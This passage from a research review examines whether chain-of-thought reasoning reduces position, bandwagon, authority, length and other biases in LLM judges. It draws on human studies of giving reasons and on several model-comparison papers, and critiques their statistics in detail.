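and zero is perfect. In earlier studies, people were right on only about 75% of the answers that they rated 90% likely.

In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten questions normally, then ten more after listing every reason they could find for and against each answer. Their calibration was markedly better when they listed reasons, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers rated 90% or higher. In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, and writing one of each produced a gain too small to be statistically significant.

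Koriat and colleagues infer that people already look for supporting reasons when they decide how sure to be, so asking for them adds nothing. Contrary reasons take more effort. Eleven of the 66 people asked for contrary reasons wrote mostly supporting ones. In the group that wrote both, the contrary reason often only qualified the supporting one. An LLM judge whose reasoning trace defends its first impression would be much like the people who wrote only supporting reasons.

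Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested the idea on bias directly in two experiments with a total of 150 participants. In the first, participants assessed new evidence on a social issue, and in the second, they tested an impression of someone's personality. Some participants considered the opposite, which in the first experiment meant asking themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

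That comparison is relevant to LLM judges because many judging prompts do little more than tell the judge to be fair. In 2023 tests by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT's verdicts still changed with the order of the answers when it was told to ignore that order. Telling a judge to be fair doesn't give it anything to do differently if its verdict already seems fair.

In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found a similar benefit against anchoring, the pull of a suggested number on an estimate. Car experts who had to say why a suggested price might be wrong relied on it less when they valued the car. But giving reasons against one's own view doesn't always help. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), some lawyers listed reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case, and their predictions were no better calibrated than other lawyers'. They were predicting their own success, which may be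 harder to doubt than the answer to a factual question.

Having to justify a judgment to someone else, which psychologists call accountability, helps even less. Lerner and Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that it makes people more self-critical only if they know about it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. They must also expect the audience to be well informed and to care about accuracy and how they reached their view. People who know the audience's view tend to drift towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said.

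Even having to justify how they reach a judgment may do little to make people more accurate. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* describes two experiments, one on a task that favours remembering similar cases and one on a task that favours weighing separate pieces of information. Participants had to justify randomly selected judgments. Their accuracy did not change in either experiment, but they were less confident when they had to give a justification.

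### What decides whether reasons help

The split may arise because jam and faces are hard to put into words, while general-knowledge questions involve facts that people can list. Mcmackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested whether the type of task matters. In their laboratory study, explicit reasoning made judgments worse on an "intuitive" task and better on an "analytic" one. This result supports the explanation well, though comparing two types of task can't show which difference between them was responsible. The finding is also useful only to someone who can tell in advance which type a new task is.

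In Koriat and colleagues' second experiment, which used the same questions throughout, giving contrary reasons improved calibration but giving supporting reasons did not. The effect of giving reasons therefore depends on what they argue for as well as on the type of task.

The evidence that reasons must come before commitment is weaker. The students in the poster study gave their reasons before choosing and still regretted their choices more. Koriat's participants benefited from writing contrary reasons after choosing. So giving reasons first is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, and the case for it rests mainly on the accountability research. A reasoning judge writes its trace before its verdict, but that order doesn't help if its answer is mostly determined before it starts writing.

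If LLM judges behave like people, an ordinary prompt to explain before scoring should help more with maths, code and factual questions than with matters of taste. But such a prompt doesn't require the judge to argue against its preferred answer, which is the step with the best record of reducing bias.

### Chain of thought on tasks where thinking hurts people

The effect of reasoning on people may not predict its effect on language models at all. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having language models do six tasks, with and without a chain of thought, on which verbal thinking makes people worse. The table shows the share of correct answers for two of the models, except in the third row, which shows the average number of passes the model needed to learn a list of labels, so lower is better.

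| Task | Why thinking hurts people | GPT-4o: without, with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: without, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether letter strings fit an artificial grammar | The pattern is hard to state | 87.5%, 64.4% | 65.9%, 67.7% |
| Recognising a face | Words capture faces poorly | 64.0%, 51.2% | 97.8%, 94.8% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | People look for a simple rule | 2.9, 12.5 | 2.3, 6.4 |
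| Spotting a logical inconsistency | Explaining it away hides it | 53.2%, 93.9% | 65.2%, 67.5% |
| Matching water levels in tilted cups | Imagined movement works better than words | 38%, 40% | 42%, 38% |
| Choosing the best of four apartments, with a clear gap | There are too many features to remember | 80%, 87% | 81%, 95% |

The analogy held for the first three tasks and failed for the others. The paper's most striking result is a 36.3-point drop on the grammar task, from 94.0% for GPT-4o without reasoning to 57.7% for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. But this figure compares two different models, because Liu and colleagues could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. Better evidence is that GPT-4o's own score fell 23.1 points when it reasoned first.

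The task with exceptions shows most clearly what went wrong. Models had to learn labels for ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess. One feature matched the label 80% of the time, and the licence plate identified each vehicle. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4o got every label right by the second or third pass. With one, it was still getting about eight out of ten after 15 passes, the same as if it had relied on the 80% feature alone. When the models were firmly told to match licence plates, reasoning no longer hurt their accuracy. The harm came from reasoning about the wrong feature, much as the students did with the posters, rather than from reasoning itself.

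Liu and colleagues attribute the analogy's failures to differences between people and models. Models were trained on a great deal of formal logic, can keep a long list of apartment features in context, and probably lack the sense of movement that helps people with tilted cups. These explanations are plausible, but enough of them could reconcile the analogy with almost any result. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models may have removed whatever made the tasks hard for people.

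Choosing an apartment is the task most like comparing answers, and its result is encouraging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 12 points even when the best two apartments were close, though GPT-4o lost two. But the best apartment was defined as the one with the highest average score over 80 features, based on GPT-4o's own ratings of how a typical tenant would view each feature. Adding up features was therefore bound to work well, but there is no such list of features that defines which of two essays is better.

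Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of prompting with and without a chain of thought, to check that they had not just picked unlucky tasks. None of 100,000 random samples from the earlier set had as large an average drop. But the 50 results come from only six tasks, so they are not independent, and the test makes the result look more certain than it is. All six tasks measure accuracy, not sensitivity to irrelevant cues, and none tests whether contrary reasons help a model as they help people.

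Later work confirms that reasoning can hurt models but makes it less clear when it does. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped models work out what someone meant in a social situation but hurt them on some physics questions where their first answer was right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) also tested social understanding, specifically what other people know or believe, but found that longer reasoning went with more failures. Length was probably part of the cause, because limiting it reduced the problem, though hard questions may also lead to longer reasoning. The models also tended to work backwards from the answer options to justify one of them. Wrong options misled them less when they had to reason to an answer before matching it to the options. This is better evidence for giving reasons before committing to an answer than most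 of the human experiments provide.

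## Which biases do general reasoning models keep when they act as judges?

If LLM judges are like people, reasoning should reduce their bias most on questions whose answers can be checked. Two studies compare general reasoning models, which were trained to reason but not to judge, with closely related models that write no reasoning trace. Wang and colleagues published one in April 2025, and *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues) followed in January 2026. Both conclude that reasoning models are still biased. In their data, reasoning models have less of some biases than the related models and more of others.

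Wang and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, and R1-70B with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the model that was turned into R1-70B by distillation from R1. They also tested GPT-4o, which had no reasoning counterpart in the study. The models judged 400 pairs of answers from four preference datasets, in which one answer in each pair is labelled as better. They also answered 400 ten-option multiple-choice questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology. Every figure is the average of three runs on 100 items. In the sample prompt, judges are told to reply with just a letter, so V3, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o judged without reasoning first.

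### Claimed majorities

For the bandwagon test, the experimenters added a sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse answer. The table shows accuracy without and with that sentence on the four preference datasets.

| Judge | Emerton-DPO | Orca-DPO | Py-DPO | Truthy-DPO | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.70, 0.25 | 0.78, 0.42 | 0.75, 0.45 | 0.62, 0.43 | 32.5 |
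| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.73, 0.37 | 0.71, 0.54 | 0.74, 0.58 | 0.63, 0.50 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.75, 0.19 | 0.67, 0.35 | 0.85, 0.55 | 0.68, 0.40 | 36.5 |
| R1-70B (reasoning) | 0.73, 0.29 | 0.70, 0.35 | 0.65, 0.53 | 0.62, 0.42 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76, 0.65 | 0.72, 0.65 | 0.79, 0.72 | 0.65, 0.61 | 7.3 |

Bandwagon bias reduced R1's accuracy less than V3's on all four datasets, and R1-70B's less than Llama 3.3's on three. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this bias. The claim would make sense if they were comparing R1 with GPT-4o, but those two models come from different companies and differ in much more than reasoning. The paper also makes a weaker claim, that reasoning and non-reasoning models are about equally resilient on preference data. The pooled average losses are similar, 24 points for the reasoning models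 and 25 for the others, but only because GPT-4o's small losses offset the large ones of V3 and Llama 3.3.

With 100 pairs per dataset, the nine-point difference between R1 and V3 on Emerton-DPO could be due to chance. Over all 400 pairs, the difference is 12 points with a standard error of roughly 3, so R1's overall advantage is probably real. But R1 is still badly biased. When the majority opposed the better answer, R1 chose correctly on 37% of the Emerton-DPO pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

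One of R1's traces shows how its reasoning can go wrong. The question asks what a character named Corelli has a passion for, and both answers name music and romance. R1 first wrote that the answers contained the same facts. It then took the majority for A as a sign that it was "missing something", and finally preferred A for its extra context. The majority's choice gained influence as the trace went on. One selected trace can't show how often this happens, and V3 lost more accuracy than R1 without writing any trace.

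On the multiple-choice questions, the claimed majority had little effect. R1 lost about 2 points on average and V3 about 3, although R1's fall in maths, from 0.92 to 0.82, was the largest of the five models. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust on factual questions, partly because R1 remained more accurate after the cue. But R1 was already much more accurate than V3 in maths before the cue (0.92 against 0.56), which is a difference in judgment error rather than bias. These questions also require a model to find the right answer itself, which is a different task from comparing two answers that someone else wrote.

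### Experts and citations

The authority bias test on the multiple-choice questions added a sentence in which an expert, such as a Harvard professor, endorsed a wrong option. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost.

| Judge | Maths | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27 | 31 | 18 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 3 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 12 | 20 | 17 | 6 |
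| R1-70B (reasoning) | 19 | 2 | 32 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | −1 | 2 |

The expert swayed R1 much less than V3 in maths and chemistry, but no less in history and psychology. We would expect this if reasoning reduces bias by supplying evidence, because a judge can check an expert's answer by calculation. But R1-70B lost more accuracy than Llama 3.3 in every subject except chemistry, so writing a reasoning trace is not enough by itself to reduce the bias.

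Wang and colleagues attached an invented reference to the worse answer in the preference datasets, and accuracy often went up. On Emerton-DPO it rose from 0.68 to 0.81 for R1 and from 0.66 to 0.80 for GPT-4o. They suggest that a citation may prompt a more thorough check. A simpler explanation is that the judges counted the citation against the answer, as LLM judges from 2026 did when Lukassen and colleagues added fake citations to better answers. Because Wang and colleagues added citations only to worse answers, their results fit both explanations.

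For the same reason, it is hard to accept their conclusion that reasoning models are more susceptible to authority on factual questions than on preference data. The cue for the factual questions was a professor who names the answer, which is much stronger than the book title in brackets used for the preference data, so the difference may have nothing to do with the subject matter.

### Order and distraction

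To measure position bias, Wang and colleagues placed the better answer first and then second. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be a judge's accuracy in the two cases. If the judge sees the same pairs both times,

$$a_2 - a_1 = P(\text{second answer both times}) - P(\text{first answer both times})$$

so the difference is the net share of pairs on which the judge followed position towards the later answer. On Emerton-DPO, V3 scored 0.39 with the better answer first and 0.93 with it second, a difference of 54 points. R1 scored 0.60 and 0.85, a difference of 25. Averaged over the four preference datasets, the difference was about 35 points for V3 and 11 for R1.

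The paper presents a preference for later answers as a feature of reasoning models and suggests that it comes from training texts in which reasoning precedes the conclusion. Inserting "let me think about it" between the answers strengthened the preference. But V3's preference for later answers was about three times as strong, even though it wrote no reasoning trace. The paper notes this and points to training data that DeepSeek's models may share. The results for R1-70B, which was distilled from R1, give this explanation some support. On Emerton-DPO, Llama 3.3 leaned towards the first answer (0.90 and 0.65), while R1-70B leaned slightly towards the second (0.61 and 0.72).

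The direction of position bias also depends on the task. On the chemistry questions, V3 was right more often when the correct option came first (0.57) than when it came last (0.37). R1's accuracy was 0.92 and 0.91 in the same two positions, so order hardly affected it there.

Reasoning models also handled distraction better. The experimenters added a sentence such as "Answer B will go hiking this weekend" to the question. When it mentioned the better answer, accuracy on Emerton-DPO fell by 30 points for V3 and 12 for R1, and by 20 for Llama 3.3 and 4 for R1-70B. When it mentioned the worse answer, accuracy rose by 20 points for V3 and 14 for R1, so both models tended to turn against the mentioned answer. In the only trace printed for this test, R1 wrote that the hiking sentence seemed unrelated and wondered whether the question had a typo. The cue still misled it, but into picking the mentioned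 answer, contrary to its usual tendency.

Some of these figures can't be right, so small differences between them aren't very reliable. V3's accuracy on Emerton-DPO with no cue should be about the same in every test, but it ranges from 0.54 to 0.70. R1-70B's accuracy on psychology with no cue is 0.09 in the position test, which is worse than guessing, but at least 0.71 in the other three. In the bandwagon test, both reasoning models have identical figures for history and psychology, perhaps because of a copying error.

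Other entries are inconsistent with each other. A judge that keeps 81% of its verdicts cannot gain or lose more than 19 points of accuracy, yet when Llama 3.3 was shown a claimed majority opinion on Truthy-DPO, it reportedly kept 81% of its verdicts and lost 28 points. V3's position-bias results have the same problem on three of the four datasets. The exception is Emerton-DPO, where R1's advantage over V3 is largest, so that advantage is probably not an artefact.

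### Two benchmarks that point in opposite directions

Huang and colleagues compared four pairs of open models on two existing benchmarks, BiasBench and LLMBar. Each cell gives the non-reasoning model's accuracy, then its reasoning relative's.

| Pair | BiasBench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.25%, 65.00% | 76.49%, 79.00% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ-32B | 82.50%, 67.50% | 67.71%, 79.31% |
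| Qwen3-30B, instruct and thinking versions | 81.25%, 77.50% | 59.25%, 83.07% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, instruct and thinking versions | 80.00%, 75.00% | 64.55%, 77.55% |

The reasoning model did worse on BiasBench and better on LLMBar in every pair, although both benchmarks consist of wrong answers that look attractive.

BiasBench comes from Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*. They ran six non-reasoning judges on older benchmarks, looked for patterns in the mistakes, and kept a pattern if most of the judges consistently did worse when it appeared. The result is 80 pairs of six types:

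- **Length** (17 pairs): the wrong answer is longer.
- **Concreteness** (14): the wrong answer has more figures, citations or technical terms.
- **Empty reference** (13): the user asks for, say, a summary but forgets to supply the text, and the wrong answer summarises an imaginary one.
- **Content continuation** (12): the wrong answer continues the supplied text when it should carry out the instruction.
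- **Nested instruction** (12): the wrong answer responds to a question inside the supplied text.
- **Familiar knowledge** (12): the wrong answer gives a well-known fact or idiom that doesn't quite fit the question.

LLMBar, from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), tests whether a judge notices that an answer doesn't follow the instruction. Most of the scores in the table are for its 319 adversarial pairs. To make 226 of these, the researchers took an instruction and found or generated a similar but different one. The right answer, often by a weak model, responds to the original instruction. The wrong answer, usually by a stronger model, responds to the variant, so it is polished but doesn't do what the original asked. The researchers discarded pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, then checked the rest by hand.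 Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the labels.

Neither benchmark includes a version of each pair without the tempting feature, so their accuracy scores mix judgment bias with judgment error. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to the familiar-knowledge pairs in particular, where a judge may simply misunderstand an idiom.

Huang and colleagues attribute the divergence to reasoning judges going through a list of criteria. Such a judge gives a long or detailed answer credit on many of them, but it rejects an answer that plainly ignores the instruction. In another experiment, which supports the first half of this explanation, they told judges to grade on a single quality, such as verbosity, and ignore everything else. In all four model pairs, the reasoning model was more likely to switch to the answer that was better on that quality (95% of the time for R1 and 88% for V3). Reasoning models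 therefore seem to apply the stated criteria more strictly.

The results by type, which the paper gives for two of the pairs, fit less well. R1 got 13 fewer BiasBench pairs right than V3, of which 5 were length pairs, 3 concreteness pairs and 5 continuation pairs. QwQ-32B got 12 fewer right than Qwen2.5-32B, including 3 of each of those types. In the continuation pairs, the wrong answer ignores the instruction, so reasoning should have helped if the explanation were complete. R1 also did worse than V3 on the LLMBar pairs that contrast a weak model's relevant answer with an often more polished irrelevant one, with 94 right out of 134 compared with 102. (QwQ-32B improved on every part of LLMBar.)

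Asking an ordinary model to reason has not reliably helped on LLMBar either. When Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short chain of thought first, its average accuracy on the adversarial pairs fell from 80.8% to 76.6%.

BiasBench is also so small that each pair is worth 1.25 points, so the drop from V3 to R1 is 13 pairs and the drop for Qwen3-Next is 4. If the two scores were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for R1's drop would run from about 3 to 30 points. A paired test would be more precise, but it requires the number of pairs that each model got right and the other got wrong, which the published scores don't include. For Qwen3-Next, even if the drop came from four new mistakes and no corrections, the clearest possible case, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight. The drops for R1 and QwQ-32B are fairly good evidence that those models are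 worse on such pairs, but the evidence for the two newer Qwen models is weak.

### Length and detail on a larger test

JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou and colleagues, provides better evidence on length because it has 291 length pairs, compared with 17 in BiasBench. The table gives the bias sensitivity rate (the percentage of originally correct verdicts that became wrong) for length and four other biases.

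| Bias | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | o4-mini (reasoning) | Kimi-K2 (non-reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 22.5 | 30.5 | 13.0 |
| Concreteness | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Authority | 10.6 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Bandwagon | 15.1 | 8.8 | 22.6 |
| Position | 7.9 | 9.1 | 25.4 |
| All twelve biases | 11.8 | 12.3 | 12.4 |

Length bias affected 57 of 253 verdicts for R1 and 32 of 247 for Kimi-K2, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Overall figures for R1, o4-mini and Kimi-K2 are nearly the same, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps to reduce bias. R1 and o4-mini did better than Kimi-K2 with position and claimed majorities, but worse with length and specific detail.

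R1 probably has more position bias than its figure indicates, because this test can miss a preference for later answers. Kimi-K2 is not related to R1 or o4-mini, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning than the paired ones are. Its results on length and concreteness agree with those of Huang and colleagues, which is still useful because the two teams used different pairs and methods.

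### Judges from 2026

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges from nine providers, including models newer than R1 and its relatives. They collected about 541,000 verdicts, finishing in April 2026. They showed every pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Three Anthropic judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) averaged 0.020.

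The position bias score misses flips that cancel out. Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.004 but changed its verdict on 9.5% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped, sometimes favouring the first answer and sometimes the second. The average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench.

Length bias, measured as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from this because they used one grading prompt and one measure of the effect. Even a fair judge should prefer longer answers somewhat, so a correlation near zero could mean that the measure isn't very sensitive or that the judge penalises length. The 2026 judges of Lukassen and colleagues, for example, penalised padding.

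The audit can't show how reasoning affects bias either, because Norman and colleagues turned the reasoning trace off or kept it very short on most models that have one. They state that their results don't describe those models with thinking on. The audit does show that a judge can have almost no overall position bias without long reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 with its thinking mode off.

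Lukassen and colleagues tested five LLM judges in October 2026, and none reached the threshold for bandwagon bias, which was 5 wrong reactions in 100 beyond chance. The judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict, and two also used hidden reasoning at low effort. The test is easy to compare with the April 2025 one because it used the same four preference datasets, plus a fifth, and similar majority claims.

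One of these judges, Qwen3.8-27B, writes an explanation before its verdict, while two decision models built on it give only a verdict. In response to a claimed majority, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, and the decision models changed 26 and 27. The lack of an explanation may account for the difference, but the decision models also had further training, and the experiment can't separate the two. Emotional tone and fake citations still swayed the 2026 judges, even though they wrote explanations first.

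The following table covers only direct comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models. "Less" and "more" mean that the reasoning models were less or more biased than the non-reasoning models.

| Bias | Study | Models compared | Bias in the reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | Wang and colleagues | R1 with V3 | Less on all four preference datasets |
| Bandwagon | Wang and colleagues | R1-70B with Llama 3.3 | Less on three of four preference datasets |
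| Bandwagon | Zhou and colleagues | R1 and o4-mini with Kimi-K2 | Less |
| Authority | Wang and colleagues | R1 with V3 | Less in maths and chemistry, about the same in history and psychology |
| Authority | Wang and colleagues | R1-70B with Llama 3.3 | More in three of four subjects |
| Authority | Zhou and colleagues | R1 and o4-mini with Kimi-K2 | More for R1, about the same for o4-mini |
| Position | Wang and colleagues | R1 with V3 | Less, but still towards later answers |
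| Position | Zhou and colleagues | R1 and o4-mini with Kimi-K2 | Less, though the test favours R1 |
| Distraction | Wang and colleagues | R1 with V3, R1-70B with Llama 3.3 | Less on Emerton-DPO |
| Length | Huang and colleagues | R1 with V3, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B | More, on 17 pairs |
| Length | Zhou and colleagues | R1 and o4-mini with Kimi-K2 | More |
| Concreteness | Huang and colleagues | R1 with V3, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B | More, on 14 pairs |
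| Concreteness | Zhou and colleagues | R1 and o4-mini with Kimi-K2 | More |

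## Is it the reasoning that helps, or a better model and better data?

DeepSeek-R1 was less swayed than DeepSeek-V3 by claims that a majority favored an answer, but its reasoning trace is only one possible cause. R1 also had different post-training, the stage after a model's initial training. Much of that was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which may have made R1 more skilled in general. R1 also uses more computation for each verdict. For the same reasons, the cause is unclear in the four model pairs that Huang and colleagues compared.

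It is easy to credit reasoning with an improvement that something else caused. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a two-stage procedure for spotting omissions in AI-written clinical notes. The procedure used moderate reasoning, while the simpler judges it was compared with used none. When the researchers reran the procedure on the same 38 pairs without reasoning, it scored 0.828, compared with 0.813 with reasoning (0.5 is chance), so the reasoning had made no measurable contribution.

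### Comparisons that isolate the reasoning

| Comparison | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, with thinking on and off | Better training or more knowledge | Extra compute, and any accuracy gained by reasoning |
| Equal compute, for example a majority vote over several direct verdicts | An advantage from extra compute alone | Whether some other use of the compute would work as well |
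| Same training data, with and without reasoning traces | Better data | Extra compute, and the quality of the traces |
| Counting only pairs that the judge got right before the cue | A head start in accuracy | Verdicts that change by chance |

Comparing the same weights with thinking on and off is the cleanest of these comparisons, although the setting doesn't always control whether a model reasons. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) examines models that go on reasoning in their visible text with thinking mode off, including Qwen3-4B, the model in the main study below. Models can also skip reasoning when it is enabled. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 short forced choices with reasoning enabled at maximum effort, and it reasoned on only 17.6% of them. Either problem makes the two modes more alike, so a comparison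 could understate the effect of reasoning.

The last comparison in the table needs an example. Suppose a judge with thinking off is right on 70 of 100 pairs, and 14 of those verdicts turn wrong when the experimenters add a cue. With thinking on, it is right on 85 pairs and loses 17. Accuracy after the cue is 56% with thinking off and 68% with it on, so thinking seems to have made the judge much more robust. But as a share of the verdicts that were right to begin with, the losses are equal:

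$$\frac{14}{70} = \frac{17}{85} = 20\%$$

The judge abandons the same share of its correct verdicts in both modes. Zhou and colleagues use this share as their bias sensitivity rate. One mode's 12-point lead over the other after the cue is what remains of its 15-point lead before the cue.

Even this measure can make the more accurate judge look less biased. Suppose that with thinking off, the judge always gets 40 pairs right and picks at random on the other 60. It gets about 70 right, 30 of them by luck. If it judges the same pairs again with no cue, about 15 of those 30 lucky verdicts will turn wrong. That is 21% of its correct verdicts, even with no bias. With thinking on, it might always get 70 right and pick at random on 30, and the rate would be about 9%. To remove this effect, experimenters can subtract the rate they get from plain repetition, much as Lukassen and colleagues do with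 their "excess" measure.

### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark with four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (subtler comparisons), Safety and Reasoning. Each model judged every pair in both orders, with reasoning on and off. The prompt was the same in both modes, but the sampling settings differed slightly because the researchers followed Qwen's recommendations for each mode.

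The bias tests were run on the 4B model. The test for length bias used pairs of answers that could be checked for correctness, in which another model had padded the worse answer. The tests for other biases added a sentence to the prompt, such as a note that an assistant volunteers at an animal shelter. The table shows average consistency.

| Change to the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
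| Answers swapped | 83.36% | 91.27% |
| Worse answer padded | 73.86% | 83.48% |
| Claimed majority | 86.55% | 91.77% |
| Demographic label on an answer | 87.80% | 93.19% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.19% | 93.76% |
| Claimed author (Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert) | 91.20% | 93.24% |

Consistency rose in every row, and the weights were the same, so a better model or better training data can't explain the improvement.

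Extra compute does not seem to explain the gain in accuracy either. Thinking took about 1.8 times as many arithmetic operations as judging directly once, while having the direct judge vote three times on each pair took 3 times as many. On Chat Hard, voting raised accuracy only from 60.09% to 61.73%, while thinking raised it to 78.78%. On Reasoning, voting raised accuracy from 77.06% to 77.77%, and thinking raised it to 96.08%.

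Voting is a weak baseline, though, because it reinforces whichever answer the judge already favors. If the judge picks the better answer 40% of the time on some pair, a majority of three votes picks it only 35% of the time. Adding more votes would not remove a systematic bias. Jayarao and colleagues measured voting's accuracy but not its bias, so their study doesn't compare bias at equal compute.

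How much extra computation reasoning takes also depends on how one measures it. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and found that Qwen3-4B used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many when thinking, depending on the dataset. By that measure, three votes may be too few for a fair comparison.

Giving the direct judge a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its accuracy on Chat Hard to 70.34%, a gain more than half as large as the one from thinking. On Safety, giving it a detailed grading rubric worked better than thinking (95.34% against 87.70%), probably because safety judgments depend on applying a policy.

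The bias results also have exceptions. With a claimed author, consistency on Chat Hard fell from 85.68% to 83.69% when thinking was on. That drop is small enough to be chance, but it contradicts the paper's statement that thinking helped in every case. The results may also not hold for other model sizes. The 0.6B model scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety with thinking on or off, and the study didn't test a large model.

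### Did thinking reduce the bias or just the mistakes?

Accuracy rose along with consistency, so the 4B model may simply have found the better answer more often. The position results allow a closer look, because the researchers report both accuracy $a$ over the two orders and consistency $c$. A pair whose verdict changes with the order is right exactly once, so it adds half a pair to accuracy. Therefore

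$$\text{right in both orders} = a - \frac{1-c}{2}, \qquad \text{wrong in both orders} = \frac{1+c}{2} - a$$

Applying this to the 4B model gives the following shares of pairs, with thinking off and then on.

| Category | Right in both orders | Changes with order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93%, 94% | 5%, 5% | 3%, 2% |
| Chat Hard | 46%, 69% | 27%, 20% | 26%, 11% |
| Safety | 79%, 84% | 11%, 7% | 10%, 9% |
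| Reasoning | 65%, 94% | 24%, 4% | 11%, 2% |

Nearly two-thirds of the average gain in consistency comes from the Reasoning category, where accuracy rose by 19 points, as we would expect if thinking helps by letting the judge check the answers. On Chat Hard, most of the improvement came from fewer judgment errors. Thinking more than halved the share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders, but reduced the share where the verdict depended on order by only about a quarter.

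The safety pairs show a different pattern. With thinking, the share of pairs whose verdict depended on the order of the answers fell by 40%, while the share judged wrongly in both orders hardly changed. Thinking may have reduced the effect of position on these pairs, or that effect may have stayed the same while the judge's existing assessment of the answers counted for more. Counting flips can't distinguish these explanations, and some flips in both modes are due to chance because the judge's verdicts were sampled.

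### Position bias in economic choices

Log-odds can separate the two explanations. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used them to study choices between investment portfolios. This isn't judging, but it raises the same question about position. Each model chose between two portfolios, A and B, described by their expected return and risk, and saw every pair in both orders. When the higher return comes with more risk, neither choice is correct. Their model of the choice is

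$$\text{log-odds of A} = \alpha + \kappa(V_A - V_B)$$

where $V$ is a portfolio's expected return minus a penalty for risk. The position bias $\alpha$ is a push towards the first option, and the scale parameter $\kappa$ is how strongly a difference in value moves the choice. They correspond to $b$ and $s$ in the earlier model of sensitivity and push.

Buchanan and Foster estimated both numbers for four small models, first when the models chose immediately and then when they were prompted to explain their reasoning before choosing. In each cell of the table, the first figure is without a chain of thought and the second is with one. The last column is $\alpha$ divided by $\kappa$.

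| Model | Position bias $\alpha$ | Scale $\kappa$ | $\alpha / \kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17, 2.63 | 0.039, 0.182 | 4.5, 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38, 1.52 | 0.098, 0.237 | 3.9, 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72, 2.13 | 0.249, 0.260 | 2.9, 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30, −1.14 | 0.311, 0.608 | 1.0, −1.9 |

The estimated position bias grew in all four models, and in Qwen3 8B it also switched to favoring the second option. But $\kappa$ also rose, meaning the models became more decisive in general. As in the earlier model, position determines more choices only if the ratio $\alpha/\kappa$ grows, so the raw figures for $\alpha$ overstate the change.

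The ratio is measured in percentage points of expected return. In an experiment where returns ranged from 2% to 18%, being listed first was worth 4.5 points for Llama without a chain of thought and 14.4 points with one. The ratio therefore rose threefold, while $\alpha$ alone rose fifteenfold. The ratio also grew in the other models, so greater decisiveness doesn't explain the whole effect.

These estimates are fragile, however. Buchanan and Foster give no standard errors for $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ with a chain of thought, and the estimate for Qwen3 8B depends heavily on which portfolios are used. Without a chain of thought, its $\alpha$ was 0.30 on the main set of pairs but averaged −0.99 over ten random sets, so the change of sign with a chain of thought may mean little.

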